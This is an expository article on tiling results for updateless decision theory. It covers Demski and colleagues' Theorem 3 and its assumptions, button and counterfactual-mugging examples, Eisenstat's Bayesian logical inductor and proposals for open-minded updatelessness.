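The proof works, but the Policy Coordination assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. It assumes that the agent is never stuck with responses that look good individually but form a bad policy. The agent trusts its other decisions because of this assumption, and hardly at all because of how it makes them. Demski and colleagues describe the assumption as bold and unjustifiable. They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule.

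### Theorem 3

Suppose an agent that observes o is considering a self-modifying action m, which would force the response r to some other observation o′. The trustor is the agent at o, and the trustee is the agent at o′. Let a range over the agent's ordinary actions at o and b over its possible responses to o′, and write

W(a, b) = E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ b)

for the value of a pair. In the button problem, W(green, green) is 10, W(red, red) is 5, and the other two pairs are worth 0.

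The proof also uses two descriptions of a response to o′. The agent can reason with either description without having worked out which action it picks.

- PAIR is the response to o′ that belongs to the best pair, the b that maximises max_a W(a, b).
- SOLO is the response to o′ that looks best when considered separately, the b that maximises E(u | o′ ↦ b). This is the one UDT 1.0 chooses.

Under Limited Self-Modification, one of the five assumptions, m changes exactly one response, the forced response r is not itself self-modifying, and m cannot change the response to o, so one edit cannot set off a chain of others.

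Fine-Grained Fairness applies the idea of fairness to single edits:

E(u | o ↦ m) = W(m̂, r)

Making the edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it, supposing the agent would have given the forced response anyway. This rules out fines and rewards for the act of editing itself. It also prevents the agent from treating the edit as bad news about itself, as the agent on Troll Bridge did when it concluded that it would cross only if its reasoning were unsound.

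Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" is the option at which a quantity is highest) concerns the value of a choice the agent knows only by description:

max_a E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ PAIR) ≥ max_b max_a W(a, b)

The right-hand side is the value of the best specific pair. The agent must expect at least that much value if its response to o′ is "whatever belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong.

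Under Action Coordination, the agent is certain that SOLO and PAIR are the same action. With q = 0.8 they differ, because red looks best separately but green belongs to the best pair. Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will respond to o′ with SOLO. It knows which rule it follows there, but need not know which action that rule will pick.

Theorem 3 states that, under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof is a chain that starts with the value of the edit and ends with the value of the best ordinary action:

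1. E(u | o ↦ m) = W(m̂, r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. W(m̂, r) ≤ max_a W(a, r), because the look-alike m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. max_a W(a, r) ≤ max_b max_a W(a, b), because r is one of the possible responses to o′.
4. max_b max_a W(a, b) ≤ max_a E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ PAIR), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. max_a E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ PAIR) = max_a E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ SOLO), by Action Coordination, since the agent is certain that the two descriptions pick the same action.
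6. max_a E(u | o ↦ a and o′ ↦ SOLO) = max_a E(u | o ↦ a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will respond with SOLO, so supposing it changes nothing.

So E(u | o ↦ m) ≤ max_a E(u | o ↦ a), and since m could be any edit, the agent has no reason to make one.

In the button problem, an agent that meets all five assumptions could press green now while forcing itself to press red next time. The first quantity in the chain is then 0. The second is 5, because the best match for a forced red is red. The third is 10, the value of the best pair, and every later quantity is also 10. If the agent forces itself to press green instead, every quantity is 10. It gains nothing by forcing the green press, because it already expects its other instance to press green.

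Besides choosing correctly, the agent needs complete confidence in its other choice, which the last three assumptions provide. Suppose it gives its other instance a 10 percent chance of pressing red. It still presses green, which it values at $9, but it values pressing green while forcing the other press to be green at $10, so it prefers the edit. The theorem does not apply because at least one assumption fails. The agent may be unsure which rule its other instance follows, doubt that this rule picks the response in the best pair, or undervalue that response.

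Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the argument, Theorem 4, which replaces Action Coordination with the assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. This excludes the button problem, since green is best if the other press is green and red is best if it is red. Theorem 3 can cover the problem if the agent is certain that the response that looks best separately is green. Theorem 4 does have a slightly stronger conclusion, that making an edit is no better than pretending to make it.

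Theorem 3 improves on Theorem 2 because the agent does not need to foresee its response to o′, and part of its trust comes from knowing the rule that will produce that response. The agent must still assume that its choices coordinate, but this assumption is now a belief about what its decision rule picks.

### The trust that Theorem 3 provides

The theorem covers only edits to a single response. Suppose the button experiment has three rounds, with $10 for pressing green every time, $5 for pressing red every time, and nothing otherwise. An agent that is sure its other two presses will be red can expect $5 by pressing red now. It gains nothing by forcing one of those two presses to be green, because the other would still be red. But an edit that forced both to be green would let it press green now and collect $10. So an agent with no reason to change any single response may still have a reason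 to change several together.

An agent that replaces its whole decision rule may change all its responses at once, and this kind of edit first made tiling seem important for safety. Demski and colleagues call their restrictions "obviously severe". They expect later work can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, though not entirely for agents that learn, because such an agent never sees all the results of a permanent change.

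Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes a different restriction. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the paper no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain, and the agent instead believes that any action might disrupt its computation. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the project to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent could communicate with each other. Demski considers the result an incremental improvement.

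The theorem concludes that the agent never strictly prefers an edit, which also allows ties. An edit that forces the response the agent would have given anyway is worth as much as making no edit, so the agent might make it. That edit is harmless, but a different tied edit could change what the agent does in a situation to which its prior assigns zero probability. A designer could add a rule that the agent edits itself only for a strict gain, as in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The theorem would then imply that the agent makes none of the edits the theorem covers.

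All three theorems are easier to prove because the trustor and the trustee evaluate everything with the same prior and the same utility function. The agent at o can disagree with the agent at o′ about how to coordinate, but never about how likely or how good anything is. With a logical inductor, by contrast, the earlier and later selves have different probabilities, and showing that the earlier self should trust the later self's probabilities required a theorem. UDT avoids that problem by never updating the probabilities it uses to choose. This also means that the theorems don't protect against a bad prior, because an agent with foolish prior beliefs can satisfy every assumption and keep acting on those beliefs.

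Demski and colleagues present their results as preliminary mathematical sketches. Some of the errors are easy to fix. For example, the proof of Theorem 3 refers to two of its assumptions by names that don't match their definitions, and some of the maximums range over actions that aren't available at the observation in question. Removing the assumption of unlimited computing power would be much harder, because the agent has to know exact expected values, including those that its own decision rule will calculate at other observations.

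## What the updateless theorems ask an agent to know about its own choices

Theorem 3 is meant to let an agent be unsure what it will do at another observation. But the assumption Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to already know how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

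### Knowing the value of an unknown move

Suppose an agent will later choose between two actions. By its own estimates the first is worth 0.9 and the second 0.4, so its maximisation ought to pick the first. But the agent hasn't run that calculation yet, and it is only 70 percent sure that the result will be the first action. It therefore values "whatever I pick" at

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

An edit that forces the first action is worth 0.9. The agent gains 0.15 by making the edit, so tiling fails, even if its later self would have picked the first action anyway.

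If the assumption fails only slightly, so that the agent undervalues its own pick by at most 0.15, the rest of the proof still shows that no edit looks more than 0.15 better than the agent's best ordinary action. An edit would not be worth making if the time or materials it used were valued at more than 0.15.

The assumption also holds for an agent that overestimates the value of its later choices. If the agent values "whatever I pick" at 0.95 when its picks will really yield 0.5, it will see no reason to make an edit that would yield 0.9. As the theorem predicts, the agent mistakenly leaves itself unchanged.

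The figure of 0.75 is based on the assumption that the pick carries no other information about how good the actions are. But the later self might pick the second action because it has thought further and found a flaw in the first. The table shows one such case, with the same overall averages of 0.9 and 0.4.

| | If it will pick the first (70%) | If it will pick the second (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
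| Value of the first action | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Value of the second action | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Value of whatever it picks | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Now the agent does better by leaving the choice to its later self, although it still doesn't know what that self will do. This doesn't justify Faith in Joint Argmax, because the theorem uses a different measure of value. The 0.90 for the first action includes cases in which the agent would have picked the second. Demski and colleagues use conditional expectations, which value an action given that the agent takes it. This agent takes the first action only when it picks it, so those cases are excluded. The first action is then worth 0.96, and "whatever I pick" is again worth less, at 0.94.

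It falls short for a general reason. Let a be the agent's action at the present observation o, let b be its response to the other observation o′, and let W(a, b) be the value of the pair. Conditional expectations ordinarily obey the rule

E(u | o ↦ a) = Σ P(o′ ↦ b | o ↦ a) · W(a, b), summed over every response b

The right-hand side is an average, so it can equal its highest term only if all the weight is on terms that high. Theorem 3's last three assumptions together imply that, for the agent's best action a, the left-hand side is at least as high as the value of the best pair. So if the agent takes that action, it must be certain that its other response completes a best pair. If there is only one best pair, the agent knows exactly what it will do at o′.

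Under these assumptions, an agent that follows this rule can be uncertain only between responses that are tied for best. This conflicts with the Vingean principle more seriously than the "almost" suggests. It also brings back the problem of untried actions, because an agent that is certain of its response still has to value the responses it is certain not to give. The agent could avoid these problems if it had not worked out how its own estimates fit together, as is normal under logical uncertainty, or if it valued actions by some other kind of supposition, but the theorem does not supply either solution.

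### Probabilities that describe themselves

Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure all involve one expectation inside another. The agent considers what utility to expect if its response to o′ is the one to which it assigns the highest expected utility. It must therefore assign probabilities to claims about those same probabilities.

The agent can't calculate these probabilities directly. In the button problem, its estimate for pressing green now depends on what it will press the other time. That choice depends on its estimates then, which depend on what it presses now. The agent needs a set of probabilities that is consistent with all of these dependencies at once. No such set can be exactly right about itself, so Christiano and colleagues allowed an arbitrarily small error.

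A small error can matter a great deal when two choices have to match. Suppose an agent presses a green or a blue button on two occasions. It gets $10 for green both times, $9.99 for blue both times, and nothing if the presses differ. If it knows its own expectations only to within a few cents, it may think it is equally likely to pick green or blue when it maximises on the other occasion. Pressing green now is then worth $5, while pressing green and forcing the other press to be green is worth $10. The agent therefore expects to gain $5 by editing itself, though the error was only a few cents. Under Christiano's approach, the error can be small enough for the agent to tell $10 from $9.99, so only an exact tie could still cause this problem.

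No computer can run Christiano's system, because it gives probability 1 to everything its axioms prove and 0 to everything they refute, and no computable assignment of probabilities does that for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. Demski and colleagues say that working within such a framework would improve their theorem but still leave it somewhat unrealistic, because the framework is uncomputable.

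Another problem, which Demski raised in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, is size. An agent can think about all the ways another set of beliefs might turn out only if those beliefs fit inside its own. This is difficult if they are at least as large as its own, as the beliefs of a successor that has thought for longer probably would be.

### When the choices don't fit together

Action Coordination assumes that the response that looks best when considered separately also belongs to the best pair of responses. This assumption fails in the red and green button problem if the agent is too confident that its other press will be red, even if it knows its own decision rule. If the agent is certain that its other press will be red, red looks best on both occasions, so it presses red both times and its belief comes true. Certainty about green is self-fulfilling in the same way. Both beliefs are consistent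 with the rule, so whether the agent gets $5 or $10 depends on which belief its prior favours.

Any proof needs some assumption here, because without one it is false that a UDT 1.0 agent never has an incentive to change itself. An agent that would otherwise press red twice is right to edit itself, and Demski and colleagues describe this as an incentive to move towards UDT 1.1.

More decisions make coordination harder. Suppose an agent presses a button N times. Each red press earns 70 cents. Green presses earn nothing unless all N are green, in which case the agent gets N dollars. If it gives each of its other presses an independent probability p of being green, then on any one occasion

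- red is worth $0.70
- green is worth N · pᴺ⁻¹ dollars

Green is better if p is above 0.35 with two presses, about 0.74 with ten, and about 0.95 with a hundred. An agent that is 90 percent confident in each of its other choices (p = 0.9) therefore presses green in the first two cases. With a hundred presses, it presses red every time and earns $70 instead of $100.

Action Coordination does not detect this last failure, because it compares only two responses at a time. With 98 other presses still uncertain, the best pair is two reds, and red also looks best for each response separately. As in the three-round experiment, only editing several responses at once would help, and the theorem does not cover such edits.

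### Does an edit carry the same news as a choice?

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes UDT's stability as only a conjecture. One commenter thought the conjecture was probably false, because a later decision may be correlated with facts that are uncorrelated with the earlier decision, and the earlier self may not want its later self to act on those correlations. The commenter was extending an argument about evidential agents, which Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* illustrates with two people who each choose a program to play a game for them.

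In the game, each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays, or an updateless program that uses her prior and utility function. She thinks that Bob is 50 percent likely to deploy an updateless program too, and that two such programs would almost certainly act alike. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does.

1. The updateless program reasons that if it pays, its counterpart (if there is one) pays as well. Paying is therefore worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, and not paying is worth about nothing, so it pays.
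2. Alice can foresee this, and she expects Bob's side to pay with probability 0.5. But she believes that her choice of program gives her no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his program will do.
3. She therefore expects $5 if she deploys the program that never pays and $4 if she deploys the updateless one. She deploys the program that never pays.

If Bob reasons the same way, both sides end up with nothing, although two updateless programs would have earned $9 each. Alice and her updateless program have the same values and the same prior, but they disagree about what to do because only the program's decision is evidence about its counterpart's decision.

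Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent would not choose updateless evidential decision theory for its successor. It would prefer a successor that cooperates with the agents the parent was correlated with when choosing. Finnveden expects such a successor to look for more evidence about who those agents were, since the evidence could change whom it should benefit.

This example concerns an evidential parent, so it doesn't directly refute a theorem about UDT. But an updateless agent could be in Alice's position when it considers its own later choice. Theorem 3 excludes this case through Fine-Grained Fairness, under which an edit that forces a response is worth the same as it would be if the later self were going to give that response anyway. Alice values the program that never pays at $5, but under this condition she would value it at about nothing, because if an updateless program declined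 to pay, its counterpart would decline too.

The same assumption, Fine-Grained Fairness, can also make an agent edit itself when it shouldn't. In the earlier table, the first action is worth 0.96 when the later self picks it for its own reasons. An edit forces the action whether or not those reasons are present, so the edit is worth only 0.90. Under the assumption, the agent values the edit at 0.96, which is more than the 0.94 it expects from leaving its later self alone, so it makes the edit and loses about 0.04. An agent that correctly valued the edit at 0.90 would trust its later self, but it would violate the assumption.

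Before analysing the argument in detail, Demski replied to the commenter that tiling results always depend on assumptions. He thought the useful question was when UDT tiles, and how unfortunate it is to need the assumptions that rule out a counterexample. He thought this counterexample could be ruled out by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier edit that forces it. He called this a big assumption, but of a kind he expected to need, because the environment should respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.

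The commenter guessed that this assumption would defeat the counterexample but doubted that it holds in practice. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later the AI, by then vastly more intelligent, decides whether to take it. The person's decision would probably correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the AI's mostly with those of other superintelligent systems. Demski answered that such theorems are sanity checks. They show that a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases, and one then has to check that it behaves at least somewhat reasonably in others. He would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose a reasonable successor. He also thought it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalised.

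Demski's answer is a good defence of proving theorems under strong assumptions, but it helps less with the successors that matter most for safety. Fine-Grained Fairness is fairly plausible when the trustee is the same program a moment later, but much less plausible when the trustee is a new and far more capable design. Much also depends on what other agents can see. Finnveden notes that the updateless program would be a much better choice if each side could see what the other had deployed, because Alice's choice would then affect how Bob's side behaves.

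*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a forum post, assumes that UDT tiles and argues that designers should not want this too early. An agent that stops updating before it knows as much as its designers may lock in commitments that they would reject. The post argues that being unable to fully trust one's future selves is a central difficulty for any agent embedded in the world, and that studying only agents that tile assumes this difficulty away. It suggests preventing an agent from modifying itself until it is roughly as intelligent as people, or designing it so that it doesn't initially want to. The first option gives up tiling temporarily, and works only if the agent can be kept away from its own code.

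### Letting instances communicate

An agent that can send its later self a message may have less need to force that self's choice. In the button problem, suppose the agent can leave a note recording which button it pressed the first time. The second instance then responds to a "green" note and a "red" note as two different observations.

1. If the note says green, pressing green earns $10 and pressing red earns nothing, so the second instance presses green.
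2. If the note says red, pressing red earns $5 and pressing green earns nothing, so it presses red.
3. The first instance can work this out. It compares $10 for green with $5 for red, and presses green.

The agent earns $10 without an edit, and its original doubts about the other press no longer matter. But its prior must give both notes some probability, because otherwise UDT gives the agent no reason to prefer one response to the other when it reads a note it thought impossible.

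Garrabrant made the suggestion about communication that led to *Communication & Trust* after Demski gave a talk on tiling at an Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In his writing notes, Demski (2025) recalls that he soon felt strongly that some proof along these lines should work, but he did not work it out seriously for some time.

Demski used the project to test how much Claude 4, a language model Anthropic had recently released, could help with the details of the theorem. He started from a rough, informal proof sketch, which turned out to be wrong, though Demski says it helped him focus his intuitions. He then tried to write a formal version, and threw away several drafts and started again.

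Communication does not help instances that cannot reach each other. If two copies of an agent press their buttons at the same moment in separate rooms, neither can read the other's note before choosing, so each must rely on its prior beliefs about what the other will do. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees heads also cannot hear from the agent that would have seen tails.

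## Updateless choice for an agent that is still computing

Two instances of an agent that cannot communicate with each other have to rely on their prior, and UDT uses the same prior for all its other choices. Textbook problems specify the prior; for example, the agent knows that the coin is fair. An agent that is still computing needs another source, and the obvious one is the early prices of its logical inductor, which can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". Much of what this agent learns also comes from its own thinking, so it is unclear what should count as an observation.

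### What a bad prior does to an updateless agent

An ordinary agent can often recover from a bad prior because evidence gradually outweighs it, but this is much harder for a UDT agent. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on its updated beliefs and therefore to refuse counterfactual muggings.

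Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1 percent probability to ending up in Lizard World, where it gets $10,000 if it is the kind of agent that refuses to pay Omega, and a 99 percent probability to a life on Earth, where Omega offers its usual bargain, an even chance of paying $10 or receiving $100. Paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $45 = $44.55, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, so the agent refuses. It will still refuse after decades on Earth, because UDT never lowers the 1 percent probability of Lizard World.

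One commenter objected that any agent can have this problem. An ordinary Bayesian might believe that a silent god rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an updating agent is better protected, because evidence can lower the probability of such a god and people can correct the agent's estimates. Neither evidence nor correction changes the weight that UDT gives to the lizards. Demski also doubted that a prior favouring simple hypotheses would rule them out.

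It is hard even to build a prior over mathematical facts that is sensible in general but ignorant of the one fact it should ignore. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to do this with a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that never sees a proof. The hope was that it would be unsure about a distant digit of pi and could reason about what would have happened had the digit been different. But a powerful universal inductor that has seen the first digits predicts the later ones correctly. It favours a sequence that follows pi forever because that sequence has a much shorter description than one that follows pi for a very long time and then departs from it. The attempt needed uncertainty about what a computation will output, but a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world.

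### Mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues want a bad prior to do little harm once the agent has better information. They note that UDT sometimes behaves this way already, as in a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the one that counts. The stakes are still $10 after heads against $100 after tails. The right policy depends on what Omega imagines when it works out whether the agent would have paid.

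In version A, Omega keeps the demonstration flips as they were and imagines only the final flip coming out differently. If p is the probability of heads given those flips, paying is worth

100(1 − p) − 10p

dollars, which is positive when p is below 10/11. After five heads in ten flips, p is 1/2 and the agent should pay. After ten heads in ten flips, p is 11/12, so paying would lose 83 cents on average and the agent should refuse.

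In version B, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying, counting every series of demonstration flips it might have seen. Ten heads in a row have a prior probability of 1/11, so a policy of paying after ten heads raises the agent's chance of the reward by 1/11 whenever the final flip is tails. That is worth 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55. The policy costs $10 only if all eleven flips are heads, which has a probability of 1/12, so the expected cost is 83 cents. The agent should pay after ten heads, and at these stakes it should pay no matter what the demonstration shows.

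Demski and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the agent's expected utility into branches, one for each observation o it might make. If the agent is choosing a response a to the observation o₁, then

E(u | o₁ ↦ a) = Σ P(o | o₁ ↦ a) · E(u | o, o₁ ↦ a), summed over every observation o

Suppose the choice of a has almost no effect on how likely each observation is, or on the utility the agent expects after any observation other than o₁. Then only the o₁ term depends significantly on a, and the response that looks best from the prior is the one the agent would choose after updating on o₁. Version A meets this condition, because paying after ten heads makes no difference in worlds where the demonstration had a different result. Version B does not, because paying after ten heads also earns money in those worlds.

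Demski and colleagues summarize UDT as behaving as if it had updated "unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". A bad prior can give the agent imaginary reasons. In Lizard World, the reward links what the agent does on Earth to what it receives elsewhere, but this link exists only in the agent's prior. A bounded agent's prior therefore needs to give sensible estimates within each branch and must not contain strong, unfounded links between branches. Demski and colleagues do not know how to guarantee this for computational uncertainty, partly because the formula sums over observations.

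### What a thinking agent observes

An agent can change its mind by thinking for longer, without seeing or even proving anything new. For example, a logical inductor can raise a price because a trader has detected a pattern. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole list of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every list of prices the inductor might have.

UDT needs a probability for each possible list to evaluate such a policy, but the inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day. If it prices 1,000 sentences of 100 symbols each, a sentence stating all their prices has more than 100,000 symbols. A sentence describing tomorrow's beliefs is therefore far longer than any sentence with a price today.

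Eisenstat proposed a solution but did not publish it himself; Demski and colleagues describe it in an appendix. He starts with a logical inductor whose prices on each day obey the basic rules of probability, so that a tautology costs $1 and the price of a disjunction of mutually exclusive sentences is the sum of their prices. A sentence is small on a given day if the market actually sets its price, and large otherwise. The division must leave us free to give the large sentences any prices without letting an efficient trader exploit the market. Eisenstat uses this freedom to choose prices that make the inductor's price changes look like Bayesian updates. The result is a Bayesian logical inductor.

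Write Qₙ for the original inductor's price list on day n, and Pₙ for the new inductor's probabilities. Let L be a price list written out in full, and L(φ) the price it gives to φ. Eisenstat rounds prices so that there are finitely many possible lists for each day, with the rounding quickly becoming finer. The new inductor has to satisfy four constraints:

1. For every φ that is small on day n, Pₙ(φ) is the rounded value of Qₙ(φ).
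2. If m is later than n, then Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = L) = L(φ). On the supposition that the price list on day m will be L, today's probability for φ is the price in L.
3. If the supposition specifies the lists for several later days, the latest of them determines the probability.
4. Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = L) · L(φ), summed over every possible list L. Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices.

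Suppose φ costs 0.6 today, and the inductor gives a probability of one half to each of two lists for tomorrow, one with φ at 0.8 and the other with φ at 0.4. The average is 0.6, as the fourth constraint requires. If the first list turns out to be right, the price rises to 0.8, which by the second constraint is today's probability for φ conditional on that list. In symbols, if L is the actual list on day n + 1, then

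Pₙ₊₁(φ) = Pₙ(φ | Qₙ₊₁ = L)

The agent has observed its new price list and updated on it. The averaging rule holds here every day, whereas an ordinary inductor satisfies it only in the limit. The new inductor still meets the logical induction criterion because it agrees with the original on small sentences, apart from the rounding. The original inductor's deductive process must also eventually output the sentence that states each day's list.

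The second constraint is the Reflection principle applied to whole price lists, so it can give the wrong answer for sentences about their own later price. The construction can tolerate this because the sentence that states the list is too long to affect the market on day m, although the inductor will eventually learn from that sentence.

### Why the four constraints are too weak

An inductor can meet all four constraints if it assigns probability 1 to tomorrow's price list being the same as today's. The sum in the fourth constraint then has a single term, today's price, so the equation holds. In the example, the inductor would put all its probability on a list with φ at 0.6. When the price rose to 0.8, it would be updating on an event it had given probability zero.

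Demski and colleagues reject this solution because the inductor's beliefs about large sentences then contradict its beliefs about small ones. The small sentence "tomorrow's price of φ will be above 0.7" may cost 50 cents while the inductor's beliefs about whole lists imply that it is certainly false. Traders will not correct this, since none of them trade in the large sentences. The solution is also useless for UDT. An agent certain that its beliefs will not change assigns probability zero to every other belief state, so by its prior it doesn't matter how it would respond to them.

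Demski and colleagues also propose a version without rounding. It replaces the sum with an integral and uses the probability that tomorrow's list falls within a small distance of L, as that distance shrinks to zero. This removes an approximation, but they do not show that it excludes the degenerate solution.

Even if the probabilities of belief states were sensible, UDT would need more. It has to estimate the utility of responding to belief state L with action a, and any sentence about this response contains a description of L, so it is large too. The agent's experience is in its small beliefs, and some rule has to extend them to the large ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two:

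- Real-value coherence requires expectations of quantities to fit together. If the agent expects 0.3 from one source of utility and 0.4 from another, it should expect 0.7 from both, including on suppositions about large sentences.
- Universal instantiation, which Martín Soto proposed, requires an agent that believes a general claim to believe each instance of it at least as strongly. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to "whatever I believe, pressing green earns $10", it should give at least 0.95 to "pressing green in belief state L earns $10", however long L is.

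Both rules would let the agent apply what it has learned to belief states it has never been in. But universal instantiation only applies a general belief to particular cases, so it spreads a mistaken belief about the consequences of the agent's actions as readily as a correct one.

Eisenstat's constraints turn price changes into Bayesian updates, and the degenerate solution proves that the constraints are consistent. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some form of real-value coherence will help the agent reason sensibly about its responses to large belief states. They also conjecture that some version of all these assumptions will let UDT 1.0 work under computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. They have not stated the theorem precisely, and they describe their account of these ideas as very inadequate.

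### The 2023 report

These ideas partly grew out of *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report. According to Soto's CV, Soto wrote it with Demski and Alex Appel, and developed new algorithms for the problem during a summer fellowship. According to Demski and colleagues, the work added rationality conditions to logical induction strong enough to define a version of UDT, but that version was "not a very good one" and the work produced no tiling theorem.

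Soto had listed such a tiling result among the desiderata for this kind of decision theory. The idea was that an agent should never benefit from being able to commit itself in advance. In comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto explains why this may be too much to ask. An agent has to decide in advance which information its later actions will depend on. Using more information lets it respond better to some situations but may let other agents exploit it, while using less makes it harder to exploit but may lead it to act on foolish early beliefs. Soto sees no rule for making this choice that works for every prior.

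Soto is "pretty sure" that only a completely updateless agent has no use for commitments, and considers complete updatelessness a bad idea because the agent would be stuck with its first beliefs. If the first claim is right, any agent that sometimes updates will face some situation in which it wants to edit itself. A tiling theorem could still hold for such an agent, but only under the assumption that those situations don't arise.

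### One coin and endless muggings

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* accepts that an agent should sometimes update, and looks for a way to do it without losing all the benefits of UDT. The main example is a mugging that never ends. Omega flips one coin, the agent loses, and Omega then asks for $100 every week. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the losing agent would pay.

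Under the prior, paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 each week, so UDT pays every week. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish still paying by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several commenters didn't share the intuition, and Demski later agreed that Lizard World makes the point better.

Demski defines a property called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies UDT using as its prior the fully updated beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the agent learns the coin's result on day 10, and on day t uses its beliefs from day log₂ t. It keeps paying until day 1,024, when its prior includes the result. By then it has paid about 145 times. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have collected $10,000 about as many times.

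If Omega flips a new coin each week, the same agent keeps paying, because its prior never includes the latest result. It also stops worrying about Lizard World once its prior includes enough evidence that it lives on Earth. But the definition doesn't specify how slowly f(t) should grow. An agent with f(t) = t also satisfies the definition, even though that agent updates on everything immediately and refuses every mugging.

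Another proposal treats the possible outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will ask only five times, and the agent starts with $500. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of what the two parties end up with, assuming each would get nothing without an agreement.

| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth if it won the flip | Wealth if it lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
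| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this rule the agent should pay twice, whereas UDT would pay all five times. Bargaining could also limit the influence of Lizard World, since a hypothesis that demands too much would lose out. Demski admits the argument is loose. The losing side gets nothing from a mugging, so it would agree to pay only as part of some larger bargain that nobody has worked out.

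These proposals make an agent learn, but they also give it a reason to edit itself. Before the flip, the agent with Eventual Learning knows that it will stop paying on day 1,024. It values each later payment at $4,950, so it would freeze its prior if it could. Demski has an imaginary opponent raise this objection, and replies that nobody has proved that UDT tiles either, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably edit itself "out of ignorance".

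The reply is fair, but it does not make Eventual Learning tile. Demski's better argument is about which prior an agent should want. Suppose designers know exactly what people value and want to give an AI system the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the system is updateless about which candidate is right, it must compromise with the wrong one forever, which could be catastrophic. The designers would want it to learn which prior is right and then use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

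Open-minded updatelessness is the idea that an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about what a good prior should be. In one representation, suggested in *Coherent Care*, the agent's state at each decision includes both its current beliefs and a prior, which can change between decisions. A tiling theorem for such an agent would have to show that the agent trusts its own future revisions. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* keep the prior fixed, so this question does not arise there.

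### The cost of planning

Appel's series *UDT1.01* aims to adapt UDT to an agent with more limited computing power. UDT 1.1 requires a lot of computation because the number of histories it has to plan for grows exponentially with the number of steps. Appel plans to present an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts.

In the series, Appel looks for environments where the effect of one choice hardly depends on the others, so that the agent can make each choice separately, as UDT 1.0 does. The red and green button problem is not such an environment. In the fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Appel combines this approach with a dynamically consistent way of updating, under which the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans. For a fixed number of steps, this reduces the computation required from exponential to "a smaller exponential", which still becomes unmanageable as the number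 of steps grows.

The same post discusses when an agent should defer to its past self and when to its current self, if it can make observations it could not have planned for. A bounded agent will make many such observations, and UDT's basic instruction, to do what one would have wanted to commit to, gives little help with a possibility one had never considered. The series is about how to compute updateless choices. A tiling theorem would also have to show that the agent would not replace its method for computing them, including its rule for which self to defer to.

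### Does a bounded agent have to avoid thinking?

Some critics think updatelessness suits bounded agents poorly because thinking can put them at a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who works out that the other will go straight has a reason to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight before thinking may make the other swerve. If both drivers reason this way, both commit as early as possible, with as little thought as possible, and they crash.

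Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Soto's post that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn a fact and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that describing agents as "scared" of information was partly a caricature. But the past self still has to decide how later actions should depend on what the agent learns. If two agents start with different priors, each may decide to ignore what the other does, and they can crash even though both are willing to learn. So on Yudkowsky's account the agent has no reason to avoid information, but it still relies on a prior that may be bad.

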